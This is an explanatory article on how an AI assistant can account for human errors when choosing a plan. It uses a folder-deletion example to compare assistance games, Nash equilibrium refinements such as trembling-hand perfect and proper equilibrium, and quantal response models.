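# How an AI assistant should plan for human mistakes and limited reasoning

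## The assistant's problem when people make mistakes

An AI assistant acts on a person's behalf, for instance by editing their files or moving a robot arm. Even when both have the same goal, the person may slip, misjudge an option or think only a step or two ahead. A plan that would work best if the person made no mistakes can therefore work badly in practice. Game theory, robotics and machine learning offer several methods for taking such mistakes into account when choosing a plan, and these methods do not always lead to the same choice.

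They differ even in a small example. A person wants to delete one of two folders and tells the assistant which. Before giving the instruction, the person can see which of three plans the assistant will follow: delete the named folder at once, save a copy of some of the files and then delete the folder, or show the person what the folder contains and wait for a yes. Both players receive the payoff in the table. The numbers are made up to keep the arithmetic simple.

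| Assistant's plan | Right instruction | Wrong instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −20 |
| Act with a partial backup | 10 | −14 |
| Confirm first | 8 | 6 |

If the person never errs, acting at once and acting with the backup are both worth 10, and confirming first is worth only 8 because the question wastes some of the person's time. If the person names the wrong folder with probability e, acting at once is worth 10(1 − e) − 20e = 10 − 30e on average, acting with the backup is worth 10 − 24e, and confirming first is worth 8 − 2e. At any error rate above zero, acting with the backup is better than acting at once. Confirming first is better still when 8 − 2e exceeds 10 − 24e, which happens when e is above 1/11, or about 9%. For a person who errs one time in five, the three plans are worth 4, 5.2 and 7.6.

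This calculation uses the same e for every plan, but e may vary between plans. Someone who sees that the assistant will delete the folder immediately has more reason to read its name twice. Much of the disagreement between the methods is about whether people do that, and how reliably.

### The assistance game

Researchers study such problems as assistance games, in which both players receive the same payoff but only the person knows the goal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines the version that much later work builds on. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a set of possible goals, and probabilities for each next state given the current state and both actions. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The game begins with a starting state and a goal θ drawn from a distribution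 that both players know. Only the person observes θ. At each step, in state s, the person takes action a and the assistant takes action b. Both receive the same reward R(s, a, b; θ), and the game moves to a new state. In the folder example, θ is the folder the person wants gone, a is the instruction, and b is what the assistant does in response.

A plan, which most papers call a policy, is a rule that fixes what a player does in every situation. Write h for the person's plan and r for the assistant's. The person's plan may depend on the goal, while the assistant's can depend only on what the assistant has observed so far. The joint value of the two plans is the expected total of discounted rewards:

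J(h, r) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, bₜ; θ) ]

A best response to h is a plan r that makes J(h, r) as large as possible while h stays fixed, and the same goes for the person with the roles reversed. A pair (h, r) is a Nash equilibrium when each plan is a best response to the other:

J(h, r) ≥ J(h′, r) for every h′, and J(h, r) ≥ J(h, r′) for every r′

Since the players share J, a pair that maximises it is always a Nash equilibrium, but so are some very poor pairs. If the assistant ignores instructions, the person gains nothing by giving informative ones, and if the instructions are uninformative, the assistant gains nothing by listening, so neither can increase J alone. In the folder example, acting at once and acting with the backup each form a Nash equilibrium with a person who always gives the right instruction. The definition gives no reason to prefer the backup, even though the possibility of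 a single careless click would.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues distinguished computing the best pair of plans from solving the game. That pair represents the best the person and the assistant could do if they coordinated perfectly before the person learned the goal. The distinction matters because an assistant in the world must also deal with uncertainty about what the person will do.

### Planning against a model of the person

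An assistant that cannot settle a joint plan in advance can still look for the best response to a particular h. Fixing h turns the two-player game into a planning problem for the assistant alone, known as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The person becomes part of the environment, responding to each situation with known probabilities, and the assistant has to act without seeing the goal. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *AssistanceZero* to train an assistant that helps people build houses in Minecraft. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) apply it to language-model assistants in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, and point out that the solution is optimal with respect to the assumed user. In their tests, they made the assistant's model of the user differ from the simulated user it served,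 so that it could not benefit from a perfect match.

The model of the person does two jobs in this calculation. It predicts what the person will do next, and it determines how the assistant interprets what the person has already done. By Bayes' rule, after the person takes action a in state s,

new belief in θ ∝ old belief in θ × h(a | s, θ)

Suppose the assistant thinks the person is equally likely to want either folder deleted, and then receives the instruction to delete A. If it assumes people never make mistakes, it becomes certain that the person wants A deleted and has no reason to ask. If it assumes they err 20% of the time, it puts the probability that the person wants A deleted at 80%, and confirming first is the best of the three plans. Earlier evidence also affects the probability. Suppose the person was working in A an hour ago, so the assistant started with odds of nine to one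 in favour of deleting B. An instruction to delete A from someone who errs one time in ten would then make the odds even.

*The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) observes that most algorithmic recommendations come from an optimisation that assumes people will carry them out perfectly. A two-step task in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) shows how this assumption can backfire. Going left at the start ends the task with a reward of 0.5. Going right leads to a second choice, where right earns 1 and left loses 1. An inexperienced user acting alone goes left at the start and earns 0.5, but would choose at random at the second choice.

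The assistant in this task can only make suggestions, and the user follows each one with probability α. If it suggests the best moves for the task, right and then right, the user reaches the second choice with probability α and earns α there on average, since their random choices cancel out. With probability 1 − α they go left at the start, as usual, and earn 0.5. The average total is α² + (1 − α)/2. For any α between zero and one half, this is less than the 0.5 the user would earn without advice, and it is lowest, at 0.4375, when α is 1/4. An assistant given the value of α would suggest going left to users in this range.

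### Four ways of falling short

The question is then what to put into h. "People make mistakes" can mean at least four different things, and protection against one may be useless against another.

A slip of execution is an action the person did not intend, such as clicking on folder B when they meant to click on folder A. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) models slips by giving a person who already has a plan a small fixed probability of taking some other available action at random, regardless of how serious the consequences would be. Game theorists call errors of roughly this sort trembles and use equilibrium refinements to deal with them.

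A person with noisy judgement weighs the options, but imperfectly. Roboticists usually describe this with a formula they call Boltzmann rationality, one of several deviations from perfect planning that *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) formalizes. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(λQ), where Q is the action's expected value and λ, the precision, runs from 0 for random choice to infinity for perfect choice. Large mistakes are therefore rarer than small ones. A wrong instruction about the folders loses 30 in value if the assistant acts at once, 24 if it makes the backup and only 2 if it confirms first, so the person is most likely to give a wrong instruction when the assistant plans to confirm. The quantal response view takes this pattern into account.

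People may also reason only a few steps about the other player. They choose an instruction without working out how the assistant will interpret it, or they assume the assistant is simpler than it is. According to the research that *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) reviews, this kind of limited thinking explains why people's choices in guessing games and matrix games depart from equilibrium. Level-k models describe it as a series of levels. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) starts with a person who acts as if alone, then adds an assistant that expects such a person, a person who chooses actions with that assistant's inferences in mind, and an assistant that expects this more strategic person. These levels describe reasoning about a partner, not the related weakness of failing to look ahead in the task itself, as when someone forgets their keys and locks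 themselves out.

False beliefs are a different kind of error, because the person may reason and act well from a wrong premise. In an example from *MindHelper* (2026), a man is wrong about where an apple is. The household robot says nothing until his mistake stops him from finding it, then brings it to him from the refrigerator. Chan and colleagues model such errors by changing the probabilities a person plans with, so that someone with an illusion of control, for example, acts as if the world were more predictable than it is. Refinements, quantal response and level-k in their basic forms do not represent false beliefs about the world. A model that learns from records of behaviour can account for them if the records contain them, and robust planning can do so by including people with false beliefs among the cases it covers.

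The difference affects how useful a question is. A person who clicked on the wrong folder will answer no to "Delete B?", but a person who is wrong about what B contains will answer yes, and only seeing the files would change their mind. The payoff of 6 for asking the person to confirm a wrong instruction is plausible in both cases only because the assistant shows the contents.

Onlookers seem to draw some of these distinctions easily. Alanqary and colleagues showed participants animations of a figure that needs keys to reach one of three gems. In one animation, the figure uses a key on the first door in front of the red gem without collecting the other keys it will need, and gets stuck at the next door. Participants identified red as the goal as soon as the first door opened, and so did a model that treats planning mistakes and action mistakes separately. The Boltzmann model's inference shifted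 towards yellow, the only gem still within reach without a key. Across all 16 animations, the first model's inferences correlated with the participants' at 0.87, although noise-only models did slightly better on the animations that contained only slips. The experiment measured how 18 people interpret errors, so it doesn't show how often people make each kind.

A person's behaviour can combine these kinds of mistake. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model a user who judges an assistant's edits noisily and also tends to reject edits that are hard to check. In their example, a change of size t improves the work by t but carries a penalty of t²/2 for the effort of evaluating it. The user then accepts a change of size 1 about 62% of the time and a change of size 3 about 18% of the time. The smaller edit is the better proposal on average, with an expected gain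 of 0.62 against 0.55, even though it improves the work only a third as much if accepted.

### Why a shared payoff does not remove the problem

An assistant that shares a person's goals still has to plan for that person's mistakes. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) shows why by comparing two small games in which the AI assumes the other player will choose perfectly. In the competitive game, this assumption makes the AI cautious, so it chooses the branch that guarantees it at least 3, and it gets 7 when the opponent blunders. In the cooperative game, the same assumption can make its plan reckless. The AI heads for an outcome worth 8 that needs the person to choose correctly, but the person chooses wrongly and both get 1, the worst result available.

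The best joint plan may even give each of the person's actions a precise meaning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a person who makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, after which the assistant makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and only the person knows θ. The pair does well if making one of each signals that the person is nearly indifferent, and the assistant responds with 50 of each. At θ = 0.52 this gives a total value of 51, compared with about 48 if the person makes two paperclips and the assistant adds 90 more. But a person with θ = 0.9 who carelessly makes one of each gets the same response and a total of 51, when making two paperclips would have led to almost 83.

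Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, trace the difficulty to the fact that actions both earn reward and carry information, and that the players start without a common language. They also prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient learning method can guarantee more than about 63% of what the best pair of plans would earn. Since finding one's part in that pair is hard even for a computer, it would be unreasonable to expect a busy person to play it exactly.

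### Five ways to choose a plan

Equilibrium refinements assume the person almost never makes mistakes, and rule out equilibria that stop making sense once there is a tiny chance of a slip. Under quantal response, the assistant plans for someone who makes a mistake less often the more it would reduce the payoff. In level-k reasoning and a variant called the cognitive hierarchy, the assistant estimates how many steps the person thinks ahead about their partner and responds to that. A learned model of the person fits h to data on what people did, without a theory of error. Robust planning looks for a plan that works tolerably well across a range of people the assistant might meet, instead of assuming a single h.

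## Planning for small, rare mistakes: equilibrium refinements

Nash equilibrium barely restricts what players plan to do in situations that arise only if someone makes a mistake, which game theorists call "off path". *Sequential irrationality and perfect equilibria* (Farina, 2024) illustrates the problem with a guessing game. Player 1 can end the game immediately or promise Player 2 $1,000 for correctly guessing whether the top card of a shuffled deck is the ace of spades. Player 1 can only lose by making the offer, so in every equilibrium the game ends immediately, and Player 2 may plan to make either guess. But if Player 1 makes the offer by accident, guessing "not the ace" earns Player 2 over $980 on average, while guessing "the ace" earns less than $20.

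Equilibrium refinements are extra conditions that rule out plans like guessing the ace. The argument for applying them to an assistant is that it will need sensible reactions if the person makes a mistake. Software that searches for the best plan to use with a faultless person may choose arbitrary reactions to mistakes (which are off path), because they don't affect how well that plan does. For the same reason, requiring sensible reactions makes the plan no worse if the person never slips.

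### Trembling-hand perfect equilibrium

The economist Reinhard Selten proposed a first refinement in 1965, which requires the players' plans to form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, meaning every part of the game that could be a game of its own. A subgame can begin only where the player to move knows exactly what has happened so far. An assistant that cannot observe the person's goal never has that knowledge, so the condition has little effect in an assistance game. In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, Selten (1975) called his earlier use of "perfect" premature and introduced a new definition based on mistakes.

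van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, describes how it works. At each decision point, a player intends to choose action c with probability s(c). With a small probability ε, the player suffers a moment of "insanity" and chooses according to some other distribution σ, which gives every available action a positive probability. The player therefore takes action c with probability

(1 − ε) s(c) + ε σ(c)

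Slips at different decision points are independent, and both ε and σ can differ between points. Adding these slips, or trembles, to the original game produces a perturbed game. Every situation now has some chance of occurring, so every part of a plan affects the expected payoff. In a Nash equilibrium of the perturbed game, each player's intentions are the best available given that everyone may slip.

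The last step is to take a sequence of perturbed games in which all the slip probabilities shrink to zero. A pair of plans is a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium if it is the limit of equilibria of the games in some such sequence. Selten proved that at least one such equilibrium exists in every finite game whose players remember what they knew and did.

Perfection is simpler to test when two players each choose once without seeing the other's choice. In these games, a Nash equilibrium is perfect exactly when neither player uses a weakly dominated plan. A plan is weakly dominated if another plan does at least as well whatever the opponent does, and better in at least one case.

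This kind of caution can lower payoffs. In a game from Dán's (2025) lecture slides, *Computational Game Theory*, one equilibrium gives both players 2, but each has another plan that does just as well there and better if the other player deviates. The only perfect equilibrium gives them 1 each. When the players share the same payoff, however, at least one of the best pairs of plans is always perfect. In each perturbed game, some pair has the highest joint value J among those the trembles allow. Neither player can raise J alone, so this pair is an equilibrium of the perturbed game, and as the trembles vanish, its value approaches the best value in the original game. A designer can therefore require a perfect equilibrium without lowering the best payoff achievable when the person makes no mistakes.

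### The folder example

In the folder example, a wrong instruction lowers the payoff by 30 if the assistant acts at once and by 24 if it makes the backup. Confirming first lowers the payoff by 2 even when the instruction is right. Suppose the person slips with the same small probability ε whichever plan they see. The backup plan is then the best of the three for any ε between zero and 1/11. It is the only plan left as ε approaches zero, because even the smallest chance of a slip rules out acting at once and confirming first is worse when slips are rare.

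There is also a Nash equilibrium in which the assistant confirms first because the person plans to give the right instruction if it does and the wrong one otherwise. Confirming is the assistant's best response to this plan, and it earns each player 8. The person cannot do better by changing only their own plan, because the assistant always confirms and the wrong instruction is never given. Perfection rules this equilibrium out. If there is any chance that the assistant will act at once by accident, the person does better by planning to give the right instruction in that case too.

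The assumption of equal slips affects which plan is better. The person sees the assistant's plan before giving the instruction, so they have a separate decision point for each plan, and Selten's definition allows a different slip rate at each. Let the rate be e₁ when the assistant will act at once and e₂ when it will make the backup. Acting at once is better if 30e₁ is less than 24e₂, that is, if the person slips more than 1.25 times as often when there is a backup. People who know there will be a backup might well be that much more careless. An equilibrium needs only one suitable sequence of trembles to be perfect, so acting at once passes Selten's test in this version of the game.

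Ruling it out takes a further assumption. One option is to assume that all mistakes are equally likely, as in John Harsanyi and Selten's uniformly perfect equilibrium. Another is to assume that the person gives the instruction without seeing the assistant's plan, so their slips cannot depend on it and the backup plan weakly dominates acting at once. Under either assumption, the refinement selects acting with the backup.

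### Which mistakes are likelier

Selten did not restrict how likely different mistakes are relative to each other. Myerson did, in *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept* (1978), by introducing proper equilibrium. In an ε-proper equilibrium, every plan has a positive probability, and if one plan is worse for a player than another, the player uses the worse plan at most ε times as often. A proper equilibrium is a limit of these as ε goes to zero. Worse mistakes therefore become rarer than milder ones by a factor that grows without bound as ε shrinks. Every proper equilibrium is perfect, but some perfect equilibria are not proper.

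A variant of the folder example shows the difference. The assistant can protect only one set of files, and the person names a folder without knowing which set the assistant chose. They may name the right folder, a neighbouring one or, worst of all, the system folder. The payoffs are again invented, and the assistant and the person share them.

| Files the assistant copies | Right folder | Neighbouring folder | System folder |
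|---|---|---|---|
| Personal files | 10 | 4 | −100 |
| System files | 10 | 0 | −20 |

Both plans are perfect. Copying the system files is better if the two slips are equally likely, because it gains 80 in one case and loses only 4 in the other, but copying the personal files is better if nearly all slips lead to the neighbouring folder. Only copying the personal files is proper. Naming the system folder is the worse mistake under either plan, so it must become vanishingly rare compared with naming the neighbouring folder. This could be bad advice for a real assistant, because copying the system files is better if there is more than one system-folder slip for every twenty neighbouring-folder slips.

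Properness also fails to settle the original example. If the assistant intends to act at once, a slip by the person under that plan is almost certain to lose 30, while a slip under the backup plan matters only if the assistant makes the backup by accident, which is unlikely. The person's slips are therefore far rarer when the assistant acts at once, which makes acting at once the better plan. If the assistant instead intends to make the backup, the same reasoning supports the backup plan. Logit choice, the formula behind quantal response, also makes more harmful mistakes rarer, but only by a finite factor.

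In 1982, David Kreps and Robert Wilson proposed sequential equilibrium, which combines a plan for each player with beliefs about what has happened so far. At every decision point, including those the plans would never reach, the beliefs give the probability of each possible history. Each action must be optimal given the beliefs at that point and the plans for the rest of the game. The beliefs must be the limit of what Bayes' rule would give if the players slipped with probabilities shrinking to zero. This gives a way to describe how an assistant should interpret an instruction it never expected to receive.

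Slips affect the beliefs in a sequential equilibrium, but they do not break ties between actions as they do in a perfect one. Suppose again that the person cannot see the assistant's plan. An assistant that is certain the instruction is right expects 10 whether it acts at once or makes the backup, so either choice is sequential, but only the backup is perfect. According to van Damme, the two concepts give the same equilibria for almost all payoffs. The folder example is an exception because the two choices tie at exactly 10.

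An assistant that acts more than once could also slip later in its own plan. Selten's definition includes these later slips, but in van Damme's quasi-perfect equilibrium (1984), each player allows only for other players' slips and assumes it will carry out the rest of its own plan correctly. Suppose an assistant can complete the last step of a task or leave it to the person, and the payoff is 1 if the step is done correctly and 0 otherwise. Under Selten's definition, the assistant may leave the step to the person if its own slips are likelier, whereas under quasi-perfect equilibrium it completes the step itself.

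Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, note that Selten's definition can admit weakly dominated plans in games with several moves, and that quasi-perfection, which assumes away a player's own slips, solves this problem. Hillas and Kohlberg (1996), in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, describe a game by Jean-François Mertens in which two players who both want the good outcome vote on which of them should make a decision. In the only equilibrium without weakly dominated plans, each votes for themselves and would decide correctly. But in every equilibrium that is perfect in Selten's sense, at least one player is certain to vote for the other, because at least one of them is no less likely to slip than the other.

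Theorists have mostly favored quasi-perfection. *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection* (2025) still makes it a basic requirement that every solution contain an equilibrium equivalent to a quasi-perfect one. But the argument for quasi-perfection is weaker for an AI assistant. When the assistant decides whether to leave a step to the person, it should consider how often each of them would get the step wrong, and quasi-perfection sets the assistant's own error rate to zero.

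Every proper equilibrium corresponds to a quasi-perfect one, but the reverse does not hold. In an example that Hillas and Kohlberg discuss, Player 1 can stop, which gives both players 2, or continue with T or U. Player 2 then chooses L or R without knowing which move Player 1 made. After T, Player 1 gets 4 if Player 2 chooses L and 1 if Player 2 chooses R. After U, Player 1 gets 0 either way. Player 2 prefers L after T and R after U. Player 1 stopping and Player 2 planning R is a quasi-perfect equilibrium, because an accidental U can be likelier than an accidental T. It is not a proper equilibrium, because worse mistakes must then be much rarer, and U is a worse mistake for Player 1 than T. Player 2 would therefore plan L, and Player 1 would rather play T and get 4 than stop.

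### When only the person makes mistakes

A computer that carries out a stored plan doesn't click the wrong button. *Equilibrium Refinement for the Age of Machines* (Farina and Sandholm, 2021) therefore defines a one-sided quasi-perfect equilibrium, in which only the imperfect player trembles. It applies to zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The imperfect player's plan must be a quasi-perfect response to the machine's plan, and the machine's plan must be an ordinary best response to the trembling plan. The equilibrium is again the limit as the trembles shrink to zero.

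Finding one means solving a maximin problem:

max over x of min over y of xᵀAy, with y ≥ ℓ(ε)

Here x lists the probability of each sequence of actions by the machine, y does the same for its opponent, and A contains the machine's payoffs. The vector ℓ(ε) sets the minimum probability of each of the opponent's sequences, which is ε for a sequence of one action, ε² for a sequence of two, and so on.

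Farina and Sandholm show that using the same minimum probability ε for every sequence, though simpler, can produce senseless plans. In their example, Player 1 can stop and receive 2, or continue. If Player 1 continues, Player 2 can choose s, which gives both players 0, or r, which lets Player 1 choose between c, worth 1 to Player 1, and d, worth −2. The sequences "continue, then c" and "continue, then d" must each have a probability of at least ε. Player 1 would rather stop, and so continues with the smallest probability allowed, 2ε, split equally between c and d. However small ε becomes, d remains as likely as c, so Player 2 plans r in the hope of d, even though Player 1 would never choose d over c on purpose. If the minimum for the longer sequences is ε² instead, the share of d shrinks to zero as ε does, and Player 2 plans s.

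Leaving out the machine's trembles also makes the calculation easier. The maximin problem can be turned into a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, in which ε affects the quantity to maximise but not the constraints. The algorithm solves it for a small ε, starting at one millionth, and checks whether the type of solution it found would remain optimal as ε shrinks to zero. If not, it divides ε by 1,000 and tries again. Because the constraints never change, it can start each new attempt from the previous solution.

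Farina and Sandholm measured how long this takes for several games, including an endgame from the match in which the poker program Libratus beat top professionals. They simplified the betting in the endgame. The times below are for computing Player 1's plan.

| Game | Possible endings | One-sided quasi-perfect | Quasi-perfect | Trembling-hand perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker, 13 ranks | 98,956 | 8.4 s | 42.7 s | 1 min 36 s |
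| Liar's dice | 147,420 | 26.9 s | 2 min 18 s | 11 min 2 s |
| Poker endgame | 21,599,932 | 19 min 36 s | Failed | Failed |

Ordinary Nash equilibria were still 10 to 100 times faster to compute than refined ones. To test whether refinement helps against opponents who make mistakes, Farina and Sandholm ran a self-play algorithm for 10,000 rounds and used as opponents the plans it produced along the way, which gradually approach an equilibrium. The one-sided plans generally earned more against these opponents than Nash plans from two commercial solvers did. The gain was around 1% of the game's value or less in Goofspiel, a bidding card game, but reached hundreds of percent for the first player in the poker endgame. In Liar's dice, a solver's plan sometimes happened to do better. None of the opponents were people, and Farina and Sandholm call the experiment a "smoke test" that does not show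 an advantage against humans.

In a zero-sum game, an opponent's mistakes cannot hurt a machine that plays its equilibrium plan, so the machine uses refinements to gain more from those mistakes. An assistant needs refinements to limit the damage from the mistakes of the person it helps.

Farina and Sandholm warn against using their concept outside zero-sum games, and the folder example shows why. The person in that example plans to give a wrong instruction unless the assistant confirms. If the assistant never trembles, it always confirms, and the person never has to give the wrong instruction. The one-sided definition then gives the person no reason to change the plan, so this absurd pair of plans counts as an equilibrium again. Trembles by the assistant rule it out. A designer who reasonably believes that the assistant never trembles may therefore still need to include its trembles in the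 calculation, so that the person's plan makes sense in every situation.

### Responding to a mistake that has already happened

The refinements so far plan for every possible mistake in advance. Ganzfried (2022) argues in *Observable Perfect Equilibrium* that a player who has seen a particular mistake should allow for only that mistake, and otherwise expect the opponent to play as rationally as possible. In an observable perfect equilibrium, the perturbed games require the opponent to take the observed action with at least a small total probability, but set no minimum for other actions. The player works out a new response after each unexpected action.

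His example is a small poker game. Player 1 has a winning or a losing hand with equal probability and can bet 0, 1 or 2. Player 2 cannot see the hand and either calls the bet or folds. In equilibrium, Player 1 never bets 1, so Player 2 can call that bet with any probability from 1/2 to 2/3 without breaking the equilibrium. Trembling-hand perfect, quasi-perfect, one-sided quasi-perfect and proper equilibrium, in the form that applies to games with several moves, all allow every probability in this range.

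Observable perfection selects a single value. If Player 2 calls with probability α, betting 1 instead of 2 with a winning hand costs Player 1 2/3 − α. With a losing hand, betting 1 costs 2α − 1. These costs are Player 2's gains. Player 2 doesn't know which mistake Player 1 made, and can guarantee the largest gain by making them equal:

2/3 − α = 2α − 1, so α = 5/9

Player 2 then gains 1/9 in either case.

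Ganzfried sees no reason the concept can't apply to non-zero-sum games. But it would be of little use in the folder example, because a wrong instruction looks just like a right one. The assistant expects to hear either folder's name, so hearing one is no evidence of a mistake and adds no tremble to the calculation. Acting at once and acting with the backup therefore stay tied. The concept is better suited to visible mistakes, such as an instruction to delete a folder the person has just said they need.

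### Mistakes that do not vanish

All of these refinements end by letting the probability of a mistake go to zero, which severely limits the plans they can recommend. Confirming first is worth at most 8, while the backup plan is worth almost 10 when mistakes are rare enough, so no sequence of mistake probabilities that goes to zero can favour confirming. The refinements still select the backup plan even for a person who gives a wrong instruction one time in five.

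Raising the stakes does not change the result either. Suppose a wrong instruction causes a loss of 20 million if the assistant acts at once and 14 million if it makes the backup. Confirming is now the better choice for anyone who errs more often than about once in seven million instructions. But the backup plan is still best in the limit, because as the probability of a mistake goes to zero, so does that probability multiplied by any fixed loss.

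A small penalty for making the backup changes the recommended plan to acting at once. If the backup lowers the payoff by an extra 0.01, acting at once is strictly better when the person never errs, and it stays better if trembles are rare enough. However, making the backup still gives a higher expected payoff with anyone who errs more than once in 600 instructions. For the same reason, any strict equilibrium, in which each player would lose by changing their plan alone, always passes the test of vanishing trembles.

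A strict equilibrium can also be a poor one. Hillas and Kohlberg give an example in which both players get 10 if they both choose their first option, 1 if they both choose their second, and nothing otherwise. Both choosing the second is a strict equilibrium, so small mistakes do not rule it out. Trembles do not even remove the equilibrium in which the person's instructions are meaningless and the assistant ignores them. If slips carry no information either, neither player has a reason to start communicating.

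Selten's test requires robustness to only one sequence of trembles, and requiring it for every sequence would be more demanding. Kim (2014) compares several such concepts in *Refinements of Perfect Equilibria* and shows that the most demanding, which he calls true perfectness, implies all the others he considers. In the folder example, acting at once fails such a test. The backup plan also fails when the person can see the assistant's choice, because some slip rates favour acting at once and others favour the backup plan. No version of the test leads to confirming first, because the slips still vanish.

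These concepts may also describe the wrong kind of mistake. They assume that a person who trembles is perfectly rational before and after the slip, and that one slip doesn't make another more likely, so two in a row have a probability of around ε². This fits an unsteady hand, but someone who is tired, or wrong about what a folder contains, is likely to repeat the mistake when the assistant checks with them. Experimenters have tested these assumptions directly with Selten's Horse, a three-player game from the 1975 paper.

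A surprising action may also mean that the assistant has misunderstood the situation. Hillas and Kohlberg discuss work by Drew Fudenberg, Kreps and David Levine, who showed that if players can take a surprise as a sign that anyone's payoffs differ from what they assumed, every Nash equilibrium becomes defensible again. An assistant that is unsure of the person's goal often has good reason to read a surprise that way. Selten himself had reservations about assuming that people return to perfect reasoning after every surprise. Van Damme recounts that Selten studied a chain store facing a series of possible competitors. Selten found that people who accept the logic of never fighting them still expect the store to fight early on to scare off the rest. He concluded that a theory of perfect rationality may have little bearing on how people behave, and proposed a theory of limited rationality instead.

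### Refinement as a minimum requirement

Defenders of refinements can accept much of this. Hillas and Kohlberg distinguish refinement, which looks for conditions that any reasonable equilibrium must satisfy, from selection, which picks one equilibrium to play. On this view, a refinement is not defective just because it leaves several plans to choose from. An assistant that would guess "the ace" has a flaw whatever people are like, and a designer can find and remove it without collecting any data about them.

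*Lexicographic Refinements of Nash Equilibrium* supports this position by describing preferences under which perfect and proper equilibria result from rational, self-interested choice. Lexicographic preferences work like alphabetical order, in which the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. The assistant first compares the plans assuming the person gives the right instruction, and considers mistakes only to break ties. Asking for confirmation is ruled out at the first step, because it scores 8 while acting at once and making the backup both score 10. The backup then wins the tie-break. This is a reasonable way to choose between two plans that are equally good with a careful person, but it can never justify taking even a second of that person's time to prevent a mistake.

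For mistakes common enough to be worth that time, Hillas and Kohlberg's own approach suggests writing the mistakes into the game explicitly. They disagree with the game theorist Robert Aumann, who held that true rationality "requires 'noise'", and argue that a theory of games without mistakes is more general, since anyone can add mistakes to a game with whatever probabilities they have. If the designer writes a 20% error rate into the folder example, confirming first becomes the best plan without any refinement. But someone has to estimate that rate, which may change with the assistant's plan.

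## Planning for mistakes that depend on their cost: quantal response

Quantal response gives a formula for how a person's error rate changes with the assistant's plan, on the assumption that costlier mistakes are rarer.

The idea began with psychology experiments in which people judged which of two lights was brighter or which of two sounds was louder. They rarely made mistakes when the difference was large, but came close to guessing when it was small. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, trace quantal response to the models of imperfect choice that Louis Thurstone and Duncan Luce built on such experiments. Economists later replaced brightness and loudness with expected payoff.

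### The logit rule

The most common version is the logit rule, the same formula as Boltzmann rationality. If option a has an expected payoff of u(a), the probability that a person chooses it is

P(a) = exp(λu(a)) / Σ exp(λu(a′))

where the sum runs over all the options and λ is again the precision, from 0 for random choice to infinity for perfect choice. With only two options, the probability of choosing the worse one depends on the difference d between their payoffs:

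P(worse option) = 1 / (1 + exp(λd))

A value of λ has meaning only relative to the units of the payoffs. In *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games*, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) had to convert the payoffs from ten experimental studies into cents before fitting one λ to all of them.

In the folder example, d is what a wrong instruction costs under the plan the person sees. At λ = 0.1, the rule gives these results:

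| Assistant's plan | Cost of a wrong instruction | Chance of a wrong instruction | Value of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 30 | 4.7% | 8.58 |
| Act with a partial backup | 24 | 8.3% | 8.00 |
| Confirm first | 2 | 45% | 7.10 |

The plan with the worst failure is best because the rule assumes the person takes more care when the assistant will act at once. For a less precise person, with λ below about 0.074, confirming first is best. Making the backup, which the refinements select if slips are equally likely under every plan, is not best at any λ.

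### Why this is a hazard for design

Under the logit rule, the average loss from wrong instructions is d/(1 + exp(λd)). This loss rises with the cost d until d reaches about 1.28/λ (about 12.8 when λ = 0.1), and then falls. Above that cost, making a failure more harmful improves the plan's score.

Suppose the designer adds a fourth plan that deletes the folder and every existing copy of it, so that a wrong instruction lowers the score by 1,000. Under the rule, the chance of a wrong instruction is about 4 in 10⁴⁴, so the plan is worth almost exactly 10. Software that searches for the highest score would choose it over the other three. But if one click in a hundred is a mistake regardless of the stakes, the plan is worth 0.

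The effect could be real, but the rule extends it to stakes at which nobody has measured error rates. The rule also ignores the effort of taking extra care, since the payoffs in the table don't include the effort of, for example, reading a folder's name three times.

The hazard disappears if the person cannot see the plan, because their error rate is then the same whichever plan the assistant uses. At any given error rate, making the backup is better than acting at once, and a worse failure can only lower a plan's value. But the error rate still depends on which plan the person expects, so finding it requires working out the person's and the assistant's choices together.

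### Quantal response equilibrium

*Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) defines an equilibrium for players who make mistakes. The process starts with a guess at each player's choice probabilities. These determine the expected payoff of every option, and the logit rule (or a similar rule) turns those payoffs into new choice probabilities. A quantal response equilibrium is a fixed point of this process, where the new probabilities equal the original ones. Each player makes mistakes but has correct beliefs about how often the others do.

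An assistant need not make noisy choices itself. *Trembling hand perfection for mixed quantal/best response equilibria* studies games in which some players follow a quantal rule and others choose a best response. If we treat the folder example this way, with a hidden plan and λ = 0.1, there are two equilibria in which the assistant sticks to one plan. In one, the person expects the backup and errs 8.3% of the time. Confirming becomes better at an error rate of 1/11 (about 9.1%), so the assistant makes the backup. In the other, the person expects the assistant to confirm and errs 45% of the time, which makes confirming the best response. Acting at once is not an equilibrium, because a person who expected it would err 4.7% of the time, and the assistant would then do better with the backup.

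Each player gets 7.10 in the second equilibrium, compared with 8.00 in the first. People give careless instructions to an assistant known for confirming them, so it has to keep confirming.

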